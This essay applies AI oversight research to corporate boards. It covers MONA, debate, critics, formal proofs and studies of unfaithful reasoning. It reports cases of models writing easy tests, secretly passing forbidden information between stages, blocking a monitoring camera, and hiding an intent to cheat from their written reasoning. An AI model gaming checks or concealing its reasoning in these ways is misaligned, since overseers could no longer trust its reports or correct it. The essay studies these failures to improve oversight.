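Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task flatter the grader. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4, so the overall average is 0.5 and the covariance between flattery and reward is 0.05. If training scales each attempt's probability in proportion to its reward, the share with flattery rises by 0.05 / 0.5, or 10 percentage points, to 60 percent. After another round it is 69 percent.

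The flattery can become more common without causing the higher reward, if the attempts that contain it are better for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates this with a simple simulated model. A trait that accompanied good actions became more common even though it earned no reward itself, while traits that accompanied bad actions became rarer. A board that keeps the most profitable of several systems selects in the same way, and also gets whatever other habits that system has.

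The framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across all tasks. If a developer trains a system on 100 different business tasks, a habit that helps only with pricing earns reward in one of them, while a habit of working out what the scorer wants can earn it in all 100. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking came to dominate even when it was very rare at the start, provided the training was varied enough. The prediction is worrying for companies that want one system to run the whole business, but so far it rests mostly on theory and simplified models.

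### MONA: approval before the results arrive

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). It is meant to stop a system from taking one step to make a later step look good.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for all the rewards that follow it, while MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates the step's future usefulness before seeing what it leads to, and later results never change the approval. The overseer therefore does the long-term thinking, and training gives the system no reason to plan beyond the current step.

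Suppose the manufacturer's system first estimates what the two companies would have spent without the merger, then reports the savings against that estimate. An estimate $100 million too high makes the reported savings $100 million larger. Ordinary training on reported savings would reinforce the inflated estimate. Under MONA, an accountant would approve or reject the estimate when the system makes it, and the reported savings would never affect the score for that step.

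Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, a separate overseer scored the tests before the model wrote the program, and the model produced more correct programs. In the second, a model reviewed loan applications in two stages. Ordinary training led it to secretly pass forbidden information about the applicants from the first stage to the second, which MONA prevented. In the third, a simulated robot was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes, but with MONA it delivered one box and stopped.

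The settings were small, and two of them had only two steps. MONA also doesn't stop a system from fooling the overseer within a single step. If the accountant can't see that the estimate is too high, the system will still learn to inflate it.

MONA reduces performance because the system can't learn from the success of a step whose value its overseer doesn't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake. Under MONA, an overseer who shared their opinion would have trained the program not to play it. A company that bought a system for its superior strategy would lose some of that benefit.

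MONA also rewards a system for doing what its overseer expects, which conflicts with Prat's advice that a principal should sometimes see consequences but not choices. Which approach is better depends on whether the board should worry more about a system that is too conventional or one that manipulates its own results. Excessive conformity is probably the bigger worry for ordinary pricing decisions, where there are outside records of sales, but manipulation seems the bigger worry for a $4 billion purchase whose benefits management calculates itself.

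### When explanations persuade without informing

An overseer who approves steps in advance depends on the system's account of them, and training can make such accounts more persuasive without making them more accurate. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval and then gave evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

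A board can read the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer, but that reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to change its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In the same year, OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing that it intended to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. A board that keeps rejecting explanations until they sound reassuring could have a similar effect on a system that learns from the board's reactions.

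Even reasoning that reflects how a model works may not help its judge. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, treat whether reasoning is faithful and whether it helps a judge as separate questions. In their study, three open models analyzed programs for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, even though they saw the program, the reasoning, the conclusion and the reference answer.

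In one case, a model generated an argument that hidden characters in a text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same character. When Li and colleagues required the jurors to quote evidence for every part of a claim, the jury made the opposite mistake and judged almost no claims correct.

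The jurors were older models, so stronger ones might do better. The result still matters for directors, who will rarely have a reference answer and may be tempted to trust a panel of AI reviewers because its members agree.

The same paper reports that a monitor reading a model's reasoning correctly identified when a hint from a supposed authority had changed the model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answers did equally well on those cases, so the reasoning was not needed. A board can similarly check whether reviewers who read the system's analysis predict its results better than someone who sees only its track record.

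### Debate and assisted critique

Another approach is to have AI systems find each other's mistakes. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Its proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

Debate can narrow a large disagreement to something small enough to check. Suppose the analysis of the $4 billion purchase rests on 1,024 assumptions, and an opposing system has found that one is wrong. It identifies which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds only one assumption is left. The directors might be able to check it by calling a customer or reading a contract.

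This depends on the opponent knowing where the error is. Around 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano found that a debater could build a flawed argument so complicated that neither side could locate the flaw. An honest opponent may be confident that the merger is a bad idea but still have to guess which of the 1,024 assumptions to challenge.

In experiments, debate between AI models has helped judges most when they lacked information rather than ability. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges got 88 percent right, compared with 60 percent without a debate, and AI judges got 76 percent, compared with 48. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year and found that judges did better with a debate than with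 a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judges already had all the information, debate was not consistently better than letting them answer alone.

Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven. At a 400-point gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debate game, 13.5 percent in a game of social deception, 10 percent in detecting code with a hidden flaw, and 9 percent in a strategy game. Success rates fell further at larger gaps. The games are short and artificial, so these figures can't be applied to a boardroom, but they suggest that the kind of task matters as well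 as the gap.

Later evidence is less discouraging in some settings. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites work by Overman and Bayati from the same year in which weaker overseers constrained a stronger, misbehaving agent on programming tasks.

A simpler method is to give the judge an AI critic. In 2024, OpenAI found that critics trained to review code caught more errors than paid human reviewers did, but also reported errors that weren't there. People working with a critic caught about as many errors as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

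### Directors with their own AI

The corporate counterpart is a board with an AI system that doesn't answer to management. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026), who works for the software company Board Intelligence, expects such tools to reduce management's information advantage and suggests that courts and investors may come to judge directors by what the tools could have shown them. The article cites a July 2026 Deloitte report that found nearly half of public companies had not yet formally enabled AI for board work.

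The experiments on debate suggest that a system reading the same 220 pages as the directors could find contradictions in them, but not what management left out. Wells Fargo's directors needed the full number of dismissals, which they could not have learned from a better analysis of the figure of 230. The board's system therefore needs its own access to contracts, accounts and staff, much as Khan's judges needed quotations that the software had verified.

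The directors' own system also needs to be about as capable as management's, and preferably from a different developer. The directors would then have two systems they cannot follow instead of one. They could reduce this problem by asking their system for objections that a person can check, and ignoring its general opinion of the deal. For example, if it objects that the rival's largest customer can cancel its contract after a change of ownership, a lawyer can confirm this in an hour. If it objects that the synergy model is poorly calibrated, the directors would have to trust another expert.

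### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematicians can accept results from AI systems without following their reasoning. A researcher or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program checks that each step obeys the rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. People still need to trust the checking program and understand the statement it has verified.

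In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), the proof checker Lean has checked the proofs. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

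The proofs settled whether the results were true, but someone still had to compare the proved statement with the codes people use to work out what the results meant for users. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack doesn't break the American standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

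Directors can check parts of a strategy in a similar way. Suppose one of the manufacturer's factories has 100 machine-hours and 80 labor-hours a day. Product A earns $300 a unit and takes two machine-hours and one labor-hour. Product B earns $200 a unit and takes one hour of each. The system proposes making 20 units of A and 60 of B, for a profit of $18,000, and claims that no other plan earns more.

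The directors don't need to see how the system found this plan, because the system can give them a short proof that no plan earns more than $18,000. If every hour of either kind is valued at $100, a unit of A uses $300 of time and a unit of B uses $200, exactly what each earns. No plan can therefore earn more than the value of all the available time, which is 180 hours at $100, or $18,000. A real factory may have a million variables, but a computer can quickly check the equivalent proof for many such problems.

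A board could ask for proofs that a purchase keeps the company within its debt limits under a stated range of interest rates, that a production plan meets every delivery contract, or that the payment software can't send more than $10 million without a director's approval. These are all claims about numbers, documents or programs that the company already has.

A system could prove at most that the merger will create $1 billion of value if sales, costs and customers behave as the system assumes. This would still be useful, because it would rule out errors of arithmetic and logic and leave the directors with a list of assumptions. But the list would have thousands of entries, including some that cannot be proved, such as the assumption that the rival's engineers will stay.

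Even for the factory, the proof holds only for the problem as the company stated it. If the company forgot that the machines need two hours of maintenance a day, the proof doesn't show that the plan is best for the real factory. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a related mistake, in which people give a system a goal that mixes what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. A proof that a plan achieves $300 million of merger savings would not help a board that wanted a more valuable company and had assumed that savings would produce one.

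### Many trials and one history

Canale and Soulis tested corrections to failed decisions by rerunning them, which a developer can do and a board can't. They collected 62 failed runs in which AI agents had handled refunds, recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. For each failure, another model named the step that went wrong and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that step, substituted the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, they restarted the agent five times with its original action. The best of the 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the control.

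When a merger fails, the board can commission a similar diagnosis, but nobody can test it by rerunning the merger from before the mistake. A wrong explanation may go uncorrected for years, and the directors may change the wrong thing before the next acquisition.

The same study tested whether models could prevent failures as they happened. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterward, but as a live supervisor it repaired 14.5 points less on the same runs. The supervised agents were small models, so this did not test weak judges overseeing strong systems. The result is still a reason not to choose a board's adviser by how well it explains past failures.

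Training also differs from board oversight because each score changes the system, so flaws in the scoring accumulate over millions of attempts. A board that dismisses the system or renews its contract doesn't change it, unless the developer trains the next version on client companies' results. Unwanted traits therefore spread mainly through the developer's training, and the system already has them when the board starts using it. But the o3 experiment suggests that a system trained this way may also respond to what it infers the board rewards, without further training.

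The board can't easily measure this by telling the system its preferences and observing the response. Højmark and colleagues avoided this approach because a capable model may recognize a stated preference as a test. A developer could instead adapt their method by training one copy of the system to believe that boards reward reported savings and another to believe that they reward accurate accounts. The manufacturer could make the contract conditional on the results.

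In most of these experiments, the judge also sees little besides what the AI systems write, whereas a board can use outside records. Rivals can investigate the company's claims, and a court can order it to hand over emails. A system that deceives its directors would have to deceive many outsiders too, some of whom profit from finding the truth. This makes sustained fraud harder in a company than in a simulated task. Outside scrutiny is less useful for catching an honest but mistaken forecast about a merger, because outsiders don't know the answer either.

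These outsiders will increasingly use AI too, and Christiano's essay raises the possibility that their systems will also pursue whatever is easiest to measure. For example, an auditing firm might reward its system for finishing audits quickly and without client complaints. The manufacturer's board could reduce that risk by having the auditors plant a few known errors in a copy of the accounts each year and report how many the system finds.
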